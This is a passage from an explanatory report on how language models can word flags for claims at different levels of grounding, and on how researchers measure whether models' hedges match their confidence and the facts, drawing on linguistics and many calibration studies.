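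Character judgements are similar. People find out whether somebody is brave by watching how they behave in danger, and most would accept that evidence, but the guidelines treat "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as interpretation with no verifiable claim. Under the four levels, the sentence is an extrapolation from what Smith did, or speculation if he did it only once. Calling all such judgements unverifiable would discard much of what people legitimately know about one another.

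Moral claims get the label "beyond checking" when they state a value directly, as "cruelty is wrong" does. Many sentences that sound moral also contain a factual claim. "The death penalty is wrong because it doesn't deter murder" combines a principle with a claim about crime rates that criminologists have studied for decades. Annotators should label the two parts separately, since readers who reject the principle may still want to look up the statistics. Labelling the whole sentence as a value judgement would hide the factual dispute, and readers might think statistics could settle the ethics if it were all labelled as fact.

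## Choosing the wording of a flag

A label such as "speculation" helps readers only once the model puts it into words. Linguists who study such wording distinguish a speaker's commitment to a claim from the speaker's source for it. This distinction helps explain why some wordings work better as flags than others, although neither commitment nor source is the same as grounding.

### Commitment and source

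In his 1973 paper on hedges, George Lakoff argued that ordinary concepts have blurred boundaries, so that things belong to them to a degree, and that hedges can make those boundaries fuzzier or sharper (as explained in Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds fair to many people, but "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds wrong because a robin is a bird without qualification. Other linguists extended the idea from categories to whole statements.

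Ken Hyland's *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) examined hedging by writers who choose their words carefully. A biologist may hedge to state a result more exactly, to limit the embarrassment if it turns out wrong, or to leave colleagues room to disagree. A single phrase can both weaken a claim and point to the evidence for it, as when scientists write "these results suggest".

Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) surveys languages whose grammar marks how a speaker came to know something. Aikhenvald treats the source of a speaker's knowledge as a category of its own, and someone who marks a statement as hearsay need not doubt it.

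In practice, Turkish speakers don't fully separate source from commitment when they choose between verb endings like those of *geldi* and *gelmiş*. For *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sentences give second-hand information, so an ending that marked only whether information was first-hand or second-hand would be equally common in each. But participants used the ending of *geldi*, which suggests that the speaker witnessed the event, in 48.5 per cent of responses when the source was trustworthy and 36.5 per cent when it was not. Use of the *gelmiş* ending rose from 23.1 to 33.9 per cent. The language models they tested did not reliably follow this pattern. English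 readers may well take "reportedly" in a similar way, as a sign of doubt as well as of source.

The usual evidential categories are direct perception, inference and report. None of them fits a claim that no observation could settle. English also has no single word for marking such a claim, so the flag has to be a phrase.

### Why "probably" doesn't fit a claim beyond checking

Philosophers often explain "possibly" and "probably" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme's *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* uses this account to treat a claim as the set of worlds in which it is true. Hedging a claim enlarges the set, up to "I don't know", which excludes no world. For example, "the largest US city is on the coast" is true in the worlds where "the largest US city is Los Angeles" is true, and in many more.

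For an ordinary claim, evidence narrows down which of these worlds is the actual one. A census, for example, rules out the worlds in which Los Angeles is the largest city by population. No evidence could rule out Leibniz's shifted history, so the "probably" in "history probably did not happen one second later" has nothing to summarise.

The word "probably" causes a different problem with moral claims. A model that writes "cruelty is probably wrong" expresses a doubt it may not have, and still doesn't mention that the question calls for moral argument.

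A reasonable objection is that philosophers do give probabilities to claims that no observation could settle, and someone who has read the arguments about free will may sensibly conclude that one position is probably right. "Probably" is meaningful there, but readers can't tell from the word alone whether it summarises measurements or arguments, and they would need to check these in different ways to form their own view. Adding "judging by the arguments" removes the ambiguity.

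Evidential phrases are useful for checkable claims too. "It probably weighed about eight tonnes" conveys only the model's confidence. "Judging by its leg bones, it weighed about eight tonnes" identifies the evidence, so a reader can question, for example, whether the formula for estimating weight from leg bones holds for animals that size.

### One sentence in five forms

The table shows five ways to flag a sentence from the cosmology passage, "Inflation created countless other universes". The 30 per cent figure is invented.

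| Form | Flagged sentence | What a reader learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | There is a 30 per cent chance that inflation created countless other universes. | How confident the model is | The figure can look more exact than it is |
| Hedge | Inflation may have created countless other universes. | Roughly how confident the model is | Readers differ over what "may" means |
| Evidential phrase | Some versions of the theory of inflation imply countless other universes, but astronomers have found no trace of one. | What supports the claim and what is missing | Nineteen words instead of five |
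| Structured tag | Inflation created countless other universes. (Level: speculation. Basis: some versions of inflation. Possible test: marks of a collision in the background radiation.) | The grounding level, and the reason if the tag includes it | Needs software to display it and a reliable way to fill it in |
| Weaker claim | More exists than telescopes can reach. | A safer statement on the same subject | Loses the interesting part |

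The percentage and the hedge express only confidence, so they could just as well describe a guess about a covered coin. The evidential phrase is specific to this claim and describes the state of research, so a reader can check it, and it may be false. A model can invent evidence as easily as it can invent facts, so evidential phrases need their own fact-checking.

### Percentages and hedges

Readers interpret a hedge as a range of probabilities. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers containing expressions of confidence and give the lowest and highest probability the model seemed to attach to each. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Readers of different languages also interpreted similar expressions differently. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident expressions than most other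 groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones.

A percentage avoids this vagueness, but it only helps if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. Terranova and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared four measures of confidence with the share of correct answers. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options matched best, followed by consistency over ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five, and some stated less than 25 per cent confidence in their choice among four options, although a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. In open-ended answers, where the internal probabilities partly measure how fluent the wording is, hedges did slightly better than those probabilities. Calibration was best in English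 among the seven languages tested, but its lead over French was too small to be reliable.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* by Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) has more mixed results. They told models to hedge when uncertain, converted the hedges to numbers with a small program trained on human ratings, and compared these numbers with percentages the models stated. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on two sets of trivia questions was smaller with hedges (21 and 23 points) than with percentages (32 and 33). On a harder set, percentages did better, with a gap of 29 points against 34. Percentages also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably on the two easier sets. On one of these, a right answer had a higher stated percentage than a wrong one in 74 per cent of comparisons, against 60 per cent for hedges.

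The human ratings used to convert words like "probably" into numbers are noisy, and a single number for each word hides much of the disagreement between raters. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762 after removing those far from the average of their most careful raters. Some people had given 100 per cent confidence to a refusal to answer.

### Structured tags

With a structured tag, software can show, hide or count flags without interpreting prose. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record to accompany an AI system's answer. The record links claims to evidence and includes scores for such things as the amount of evidence, its freshness and how well it fits together. Software then tries a list of rules in order and applies the first that matches:

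1. *Speculative*: the evidence score is below 0.05.
2. *Contested*: there is some evidence, but it fits together poorly.
3. *Outdated*: the evidence is not fresh enough.
4. *Stable*: the scores for evidence, coherence, attribution and grounded confidence are all high.
5. *Probable*: there is moderate evidence and the model states moderate confidence, or grounded confidence is fairly high.
6. *Uncertain*: nothing else matches.

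"Speculative" here means having little evidence, whatever the reason. A guess about a dinosaur's tongue and a claim about why anything exists could both score zero and get the same label. The rule for "probable" also mixes grounding with confidence. If a claim has an evidence score of 0.40 and middling scores elsewhere, a rise in the model's stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.50 can be enough to change the label from "uncertain" to "probable".

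Another rule in the proposal is more useful for grounding flags. Software that cannot produce a score must record it as missing and give a reason, and must never enter zero. One reason could be "No observation would settle this", which would distinguish untestable claims from untested ones. The present rules ignore that difference and skip any condition that needs a missing score, so an uncheckable claim would often be labeled "uncertain", which again sounds like a statement about confidence.

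Ozturk and Aydiner also report several failures that show how hard it is to fill in such a record automatically. They tried to measure whether evidence supports a claim by counting the words the two share. On examples built for the purpose, the average score was 0.89 when the evidence contradicted the claim and 0.78 when it supported the claim. Evidence that did not address the claim almost always scored lower than evidence that contradicted it. Contradicting evidence scored high because changing a date or adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but leaves nearly all its words in place.

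A separate program for detecting contradictions did better on constructed examples than on answers that a working system had generated. On the constructed examples, it caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones. On the generated answers, the main version caught 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. In another experiment, the software selected a passage containing the right answer in 221 cases, but in 118 of them it cut that text out before it reached the model. After a repair, the text reached the model every time. A tag that names a document therefore doesn't show that the model received the relevant passage.

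Ozturk and Aydiner have not yet tested whether their system applies the labels consistently. For now, structured tags seem most useful in training data, where people can write and correct them. A developer can tag each claim in the training examples and have the model express each tag to readers as a phrase.

### Retreating to a weaker claim

Instead of adding words to a doubtful claim, a model can replace it with one that is more likely to be true. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the largest US city?" and a model that leans towards Los Angeles. The model could answer "possibly Los Angeles", give a percentage or decline to answer. Their method produces "a coastal city", which is true of New York as well. It works as follows:

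1. A model answers the same question 100 times, and another model groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting from the most frequent answer, the software adds the groups closest to it in meaning, which produces a series of larger and larger sets. If the main answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent.
3. For each set, a model writes a claim that is true of every answer in the set and false of the answers outside it.
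4. Questions with known answers show how large the sets must be to keep errors below a chosen limit.

The last step uses a statistical test to give the guarantee

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and α is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The guarantee applies to new questions of the same kind as the ones used for calibration.

One test question asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. Its first weaker claim, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The still weaker "A major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct. On the same set of hard questions, the method gave a small model a higher share of correct answers than GPT-4o, which had answered more specifically. However, Jiang and colleagues found that the answers contained steadily less new information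 as the claims became weaker. The full procedure needs a hundred answers and several further model calls per question, though they also trained a smaller model to do the rewriting in one step.

A reader who sees "a coastal city" doesn't learn that the model's more specific guess was Los Angeles, or even that the model made its answer less specific. That may suit software that needs a plain statement, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to follow the model's reasoning.

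Claims that can't be checked pose a deeper problem, because the calibration step needs questions with known answers and "Why does anything exist?" has none. Weakening the claim doesn't help much. "Everything exists because nothingness is unstable" can become "everything exists for some reason", which is no easier to check. "Something exists" is easy to confirm but no longer answers the question. Weakening a claim is a good choice only where the weaker version has better support and still answers the reader's question. If there is little evidence for a weight of eight tonnes, "it weighed several tonnes" may be enough for a museum visitor.

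### How people respond to the wording

Language models already use many phrases that sound like appeals to evidence. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these, the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Of these answers, 31.9 per cent mentioned research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. A hand check suggested that about a third of the detected mentions were false alarms. Without those, there would still be about sixteen answers that mention an authority for each one that contains a web address. Some platforms may also have shown links that the saved conversations do not include.

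"Research suggests" is a poor flag because it refers to evidence without identifying any, and it makes claims with very different levels of grounding sound alike. An evidential phrase should name the study, the measurement or at least the kind of observation involved.

Biswas and Lin also classified what users did next as checking (asking for a source or for confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer) or accepting (carrying on). Users checked or challenged in 28.7 per cent of cases. Both were slightly more common, relative to accepting, when an answer contained uncertainty wording, and the balance between them shifted towards checking by 6 per cent. The shift was 26 per cent in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users were also less likely to challenge an uncertain answer.

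These are correlations, and models may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would check anyway. The study also counts only follow-up questions to the chatbot as checking, because its records don't show whether anyone opened a link or consulted a book. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the system that produced the doubtful claim. A flag that names a possible test at least gives the user a way to check the claim without relying on the chatbot.

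Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured reliance more directly in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and include an epistemic marker in each answer. When GPT-4o used a strong marker such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin. The two smaller models were wrong far more often.

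Bilingual volunteers then saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. This part excluded Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Volunteers relied on strongly worded answers 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. Multiplying these figures by GPT-4o's error rates puts the risk of a reader relying on a strongly worded wrong answer at about 7 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Japanese.

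GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers when they were in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges carry less warning in a language where speakers use them routinely. Over-flagging could have the same effect in any language, since readers come to treat a phrase that accompanies most sentences as part of the style. Developers should also test translated flags with native speakers, because wording that works in English may not work in another language.

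Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely on plain, unmarked statements even more than on strongly worded ones. A reader may therefore treat an unflagged guess as an established fact.

### A wording for each level

Readers trust plain statements most, so a model should keep them mainly for checked claims. Claims at the other levels need a phrase about the evidence, and if the model's confidence also matters, the model can state it separately.

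| Grounding level | What the wording should include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Usually nothing extra, or the measurement if readers may want it | The radiation has a temperature of 2.725 kelvin. |
| Extrapolation | The evidence and the pattern that leads from it to the claim | Judging by how leg bones thicken with weight in living animals, it weighed about eight tonnes. |
| Speculation | What is missing, and what would count as evidence | Its tongue may have been blue, but no skin or pigment survives to show it. |
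| Beyond checking | That observation can't decide, what else bears on the claim, and the model's view if it has one | No experiment could show that cruelty is wrong, but I am confident that it is, because of what it does to its victims. |

Checked claims need a flag when they follow less well-grounded ones. After two sentences about other universes, a reader may mistake a measurement for more speculation, and "satellites have measured" is enough to show that it isn't. Extrapolations as secure as the explanation for the cosmic background radiation don't need a flag.

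A flag for speculation can use "may" if the rest of the sentence explains what is missing and whether anyone could still find it. A reader who sees "Nobody has looked yet" might look or wait for an answer, which would be pointless in the tongue example.

Different kinds of uncheckable claims need different wording. "This is a question for argument rather than measurement" works for ethics and metaphysics, where arguments can change people's minds. It would sound pompous after "the sea is more beautiful than the mountains", where "to my taste" or "many people feel" is more natural. For Leibniz's shifted universe, it is clearest to explain that the claim can't be checked because the shifted and unshifted histories would look exactly the same to everyone in them.

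Mathematical claims need only a mention of whether they have been proved, such as "Euclid proved this" or "nobody has proved it, though computers have found no exception". Confidence needs separate wording because mathematicians can be almost certain of a statement that has no proof, and "probably true" would leave out the lack of a proof.

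## Measuring whether a model's hedges match its confidence

Flags and hedges often appear in the same sentence, so training a model to produce flags can easily disturb the hedges it already uses. Developers should measure those hedges before and after training. The usual method scores faithful calibration, which is how well a model's hedges match its confidence. This needs no list of right answers, but it can't show whether anyone could check a claim.

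### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined a score that several later papers use. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second language model, the judge, splits the answer into claims.
2. The judge rates the *decisiveness* of each claim from 0 to 1, meaning how sure the wording sounds.
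3. The model answers the same question again, usually 20 times. Its confidence in a claim is the share of these new answers that do not contradict it. The name for this estimate is *sampling consistency*.
4. The *faithfulness score* is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

For an answer with N claims, this is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model says that a little-known film director was born in Lyon. Asked ten more times, it gives six answers that do not contradict this and four that name other cities, so its confidence is 0.6. The table shows how the wording of the first answer affects its score. Each hedge's rating is the average that a judge gave to 110 sentences containing it in Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

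| Wording | Decisiveness | Gap from 0.6 | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Lyon. | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| It is almost certain that he was born in Lyon. | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| It is likely that he was born in Lyon. | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| It is unlikely that he was born in Lyon. | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Expressing too much doubt lowers the score as much as expressing too little. If the model had named Lyon all ten times, the plain sentence would score 1 and the one with "likely" would score 0.71.

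The score averages over the claims in an answer, so it can hide a mismatch in the claim that matters most. An answer with nine plain claims that the model always repeats and one unhedged guess with a confidence of 0.6 still scores 0.96. Developers who care about changes within a paragraph should keep the score for each claim.

### Averaging across confidence levels

A simple average over many answers would mostly reflect how easy the questions are. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so each of its scores equals its confidence. It would still average 0.9 on questions it answers with 90 per cent consistency.

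Yona and colleagues therefore use *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. Each bin counts equally, however few answers it contains. A model that never hedges gets about 0.95 in the top bin, about 0.05 in the bottom bin, and 0.5 overall. A perfect match between wording and confidence gives 1.

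The cMFG formula gives higher scores to wording in the middle of the scale, even when that wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. A model that states everything flatly scores 0.5, which researchers usually treat as the score for all unrelated wording. A model that puts "likely" in front of every claim has a constant decisiveness of 0.71 and, with answers in all ten bins, a cMFG of about 0.71. A model that calls every claim a toss-up has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a cMFG of 0.75. Neither model's hedges show which claims it is surer of, so a cMFG below about 0.75 is hard to interpret without a second figure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

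### How current models score

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models hardly ever did, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. With such an instruction, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure. Given the same instruction, Gemini Ultra scored only 0.59 on the other set.

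*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including trivia, school science and mathematics. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried four such instructions, including one to hedge "as a human would", and kept the best one for each model and dataset. The averages still reached only 0.50 to 0.62, and no wording was reliably better than the others. Models also did not hedge more on the datasets where they were less consistent. The correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was statistically reliable for only two of the 16 models.

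Scores improved more when the prompt told the model that it had excellent awareness of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, this prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Without the description of self-awareness, the examples raised GPT-4o mini's score only to about 0.69. In 83 per cent of comparisons, human judges preferred answers produced with the full prompt to those produced with a simple instruction to hedge.

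These gains are hard to interpret, because a model that called everything a toss-up would also score 0.75. When Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, the average confidence behind different hedges became more alike in all of them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more hedging overall rather than better-placed hedges.

Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In May 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* still described language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

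### Do hedges have a stable meaning for the model?

The faithfulness score assumes that a model should use hedges as people do. But a model could use them differently and still be consistent. If it reliably wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, a reader who knew this could still learn something about its confidence from the word. Two studies have looked for such patterns.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined *marker confidence* as how often a model is right when it uses a particular epistemic marker. If 80 per cent of the answers with "fairly certain" are right, that marker's confidence is 0.8. They calculated these values for seven models on seven datasets, including medical, legal and mathematical questions, then tested how well the values predicted accuracy on new questions.

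For new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 8 percentage points on average. For questions from a different dataset, the error rose to 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for percentages that the models stated directly. The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. For example, answers marked "fairly certain" might be more accurate than those marked "probably" on medical questions but not on legal ones. The accuracy of answers with a given marker depended mostly on how difficult the dataset was.

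Those results concern whether answers are right, so they don't show whether the hedges match the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan addressed this with *marker internal confidence*, the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker. They told 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets with at most one marker per sentence. Another model extracted the markers and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan dropped markers that appeared fewer than ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker.

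They then predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the marker alone. For five of the models, the table gives the average error of these predictions on a 0 to 1 scale and the rank correlation of markers between datasets.

| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
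| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error more than doubled for GPT-5 when the type of question changed, but rose only slightly for Qwen3-32B and the two Gemini models. But a small error does not mean the markers are informative. In the Gemini models, confidence varied so little from marker to marker that almost any marker would have predicted it about equally well.

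The apparent stability in how Qwen3-32B's markers rank from confident to doubtful came mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The rank correlation was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. The choice between "probably" and "might" carried much less information. Eleven of the 13 models showed a similar drop, and Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two exceptions.

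Liu and Cohan also report Qwen3-32B's average confidence when it used particular hedging words, and a reader would struggle to judge that confidence from the word alone. When the model wrote "possibly", its confidence averaged 0.86 on science exam questions, 0.50 on PopQA and 0.24 on a task that asks whether a given response contains invented facts. "Probably" averaged 0.66 on PopQA. A "possibly" about chemistry therefore meant more confidence, on average, than a "probably" about a film director. The model also once wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although none of its repeated answers contradicted this.

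A model's hedges are thus somewhat informative within one type of question, but a user can't assume that a hedging word signals the same confidence about film as it did about chemistry. For developers, the evidence best supports preserving the distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences during training.

### Calibration against the facts

Sampling consistency can also be compared with the truth, provided that the questions have known answers. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

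ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best possible value for both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them are right. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 40 wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.24. Another model also gets 60 right, but it has a confidence of 0.9 in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15, because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

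If the first model states all 100 answers without hedging, its ECE is still 0, because the calculation uses the hidden confidence of 0.6. Its readers see 100 equally firm statements, 40 of them false, and each answer has a faithfulness score of only 0.6. A model can therefore have perfect factual calibration and poor faithful calibration. Conversely, when a model repeats the same error every time without a hedge, that answer gets a perfect faithfulness score and the worst possible Brier score.

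Real models show a similar separation. In *MetaFaith*, the correlations between cMFG and these two measures were mostly weak to moderate. The researchers also applied three methods for improving factual calibration to four models that already had an instruction to hedge:

- Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make a model's probabilities more or less extreme, had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.62 to 0.68 on science questions, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.57 to 0.53 on PopQA.
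- Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them first, lowered cMFG to between 0.17 and 0.29 in every test.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance, which estimates confidence mainly from the tokens that matter most to the meaning, lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.17.

The last result probably shows less than it seems to. That method produces a new confidence estimate but does not change the wording, so the fall presumably comes from putting a different number into the formula. The results still give developers a reason to track both kinds of calibration, since improving one does not guarantee that the other will improve.

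### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

When the test came out, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5 at high effort and 64 per cent for Grok 4, though both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 per cent but answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly.

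A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the answers a model gives are more reliable. Out of 100 questions, these figures imply that GPT-5 gave about 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones, while Claude 4.5 Haiku gave 16 right and 22 wrong. Haiku gave far fewer answers of both kinds, but for each model a little over 40 per cent of the answers given were right.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that a model that avoids errors by declining to answer must also withhold some right answers, as long as its confidence separates right from wrong answers imperfectly. In a simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25 per cent of its answers wrong, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 71 per cent of comparisons. To reduce its errors to 5 per cent, the model had to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. When the right answer had higher confidence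 in 85 per cent of comparisons, which is near the top of what published methods achieve on realistic factual questions, the model still had to withhold about 28 per cent. Hedging avoids this loss because the model can give a doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful.

The guessing rate measures whether a model answers, so it can't replace a measure of how the model words its answers. It also doesn't measure grounding, since every question in the test has an answer that somebody can look up.

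### Errors from sampling and from the judge

A few repeated answers give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model would agree with its claim 60 per cent of the time in the long run, an estimate from ten answers is typically off by about 0.15, and one from 20 answers by about 0.11. These errors do not cancel out in the faithfulness score, because a gap in either direction lowers the score. With 20 answers, even a model whose wording matched its true confidence of 0.6 would score only about 0.91. Using the same questions and the same number of repeated answers to compare a model before and after training removes much of this problem.

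The result also depends on how researchers estimate confidence. On PopQA, *MetaFaith* reported a cMFG of 0.52 for Qwen2.5 7B when it used sampling consistency, but 0.13 when it used the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The sampling settings matter too, since picking unlikely tokens more often will produce more contradictions.

Judge models are good at spotting contradictions. Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with human annotators on 98 per cent of 300 examples. Rating decisiveness is harder for both models and people. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had 14 people rate how assertive 800 texts sounded, including newspaper comments, political arguments and scientific writing. A typical person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the group average. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.68 on the same texts,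 about as good as a typical rater. A newer judge is not necessarily better, since GPT-5 reached only 0.55.

The judge's ratings depend heavily on its instructions. On 300 hedged answers, ratings produced with the prompt from *MetaFaith* had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of the hedges, compared with 0.21 for the earlier prompt by Yona and colleagues. cMFG scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Even the better prompt contains examples that are hard to reconcile, rating "was probably born in Épinal" at 0.689 but a sentence in which certain losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution at 0.267. Such errors partly average out over many sentences, and the judge's mean rating for "likely" is 0.71, close to the 0.70 that people typically give.

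Software that extracts hedges sometimes picks out words that don't express uncertainty. Liu and Cohan's list of GPT-5's markers includes "often", from the sentence "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae". Here "often" describes frequency, which a writer can be completely sure of.

Grounding flags could confuse a judge in the same way. A sentence such as "No experiment could show that cruelty is wrong, but I am confident that it is" expresses firm confidence, but a judge might rate it as less confident because of the first half. The model's cMFG could then fall after training even if its hedges matched its confidence as well as before. Developers can check for this by having the judge rate the same claims with and without flags. The ratings should be the same when the flag doesn't change the confidence expressed.

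Researchers leave refusals out of cMFG because they contain no claim to rate. In the tests by Yona and colleagues, an instruction to hedge raised the share of refusals from 1 to 10 per cent. If a model learned to answer "nobody can know", cMFG would exclude its answers to the questions where a flag matters most. The baseline should therefore record the share of refusals alongside cMFG, separately for each grounding level.

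## What in the model could tell checkable claims from uncheckable ones

If a model already distinguishes checkable claims from uncheckable ones, training only has to connect that distinction to the model's wording. Otherwise the model may learn to flag another feature that the uncheckable claims in its training examples share, such as philosophical vocabulary. Researchers have looked for related distinctions in models' confidence, their answers to unanswerable questions, their judgements of single statements and their internal activity.

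### Why consistent answers don't make a claim checkable

High sampling consistency can come from evidence, since a well-documented fact appears many times in the training text. It can also arise because the text favours one side of a question that no observation could settle, or because developers used *character training*, which is fine-tuning that gives a model a stable personality and values. A model trained this way may condemn cruelty in ten answers out of ten. The same model may give four different years for the railway's arrival in a small village, although anyone could find the date in the county archive.

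| | The model's answers agree | The model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the claim | Water contains hydrogen | The railway reached the village in 1887 |
| No observation would settle the claim | Cruelty is wrong | The sea is more beautiful than the mountains |

A flag based on low confidence marks the right-hand column instead of the bottom row, where the uncheckable claims are. Changing the confidence threshold only moves the border between the columns, and asking each question more times doesn't help either.

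Consistency could still be a useful substitute if models' answers varied for nearly every uncheckable claim and rarely for checkable ones. Researchers could test this by repeatedly asking a model several hundred moral and metaphysical questions, mixed with questions about obscure facts.

There is indirect evidence that answers can agree without good grounds. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 recent models whether share prices would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. When the prompt included a panel of market indicators, the models that made a prediction agreed with one another 90 per cent of the time. Their predictions had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50 per cent". Aggarwal attributes the agreement to a shared habit of following recent price trends. The study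 measured agreement between models on claims that anyone could check two weeks later, so it doesn't show how one model behaves on metaphysics.

Models can also be overconfident about claims that are easy to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Running the code would show whether a solution worked, but every model overestimated its success rate.

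### Recognising questions without answers

A model might instead recognise what kind of question it has been asked. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built the SelfAware dataset to test this. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all considered unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from existing question sets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. A program then checked whether each model had expressed uncertainty by comparing its answers with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty.

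The score was F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain answer. *Precision* is the share of uncertain answers given to unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored 75 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 85 per cent. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question in the full collection would score about 47 per cent.

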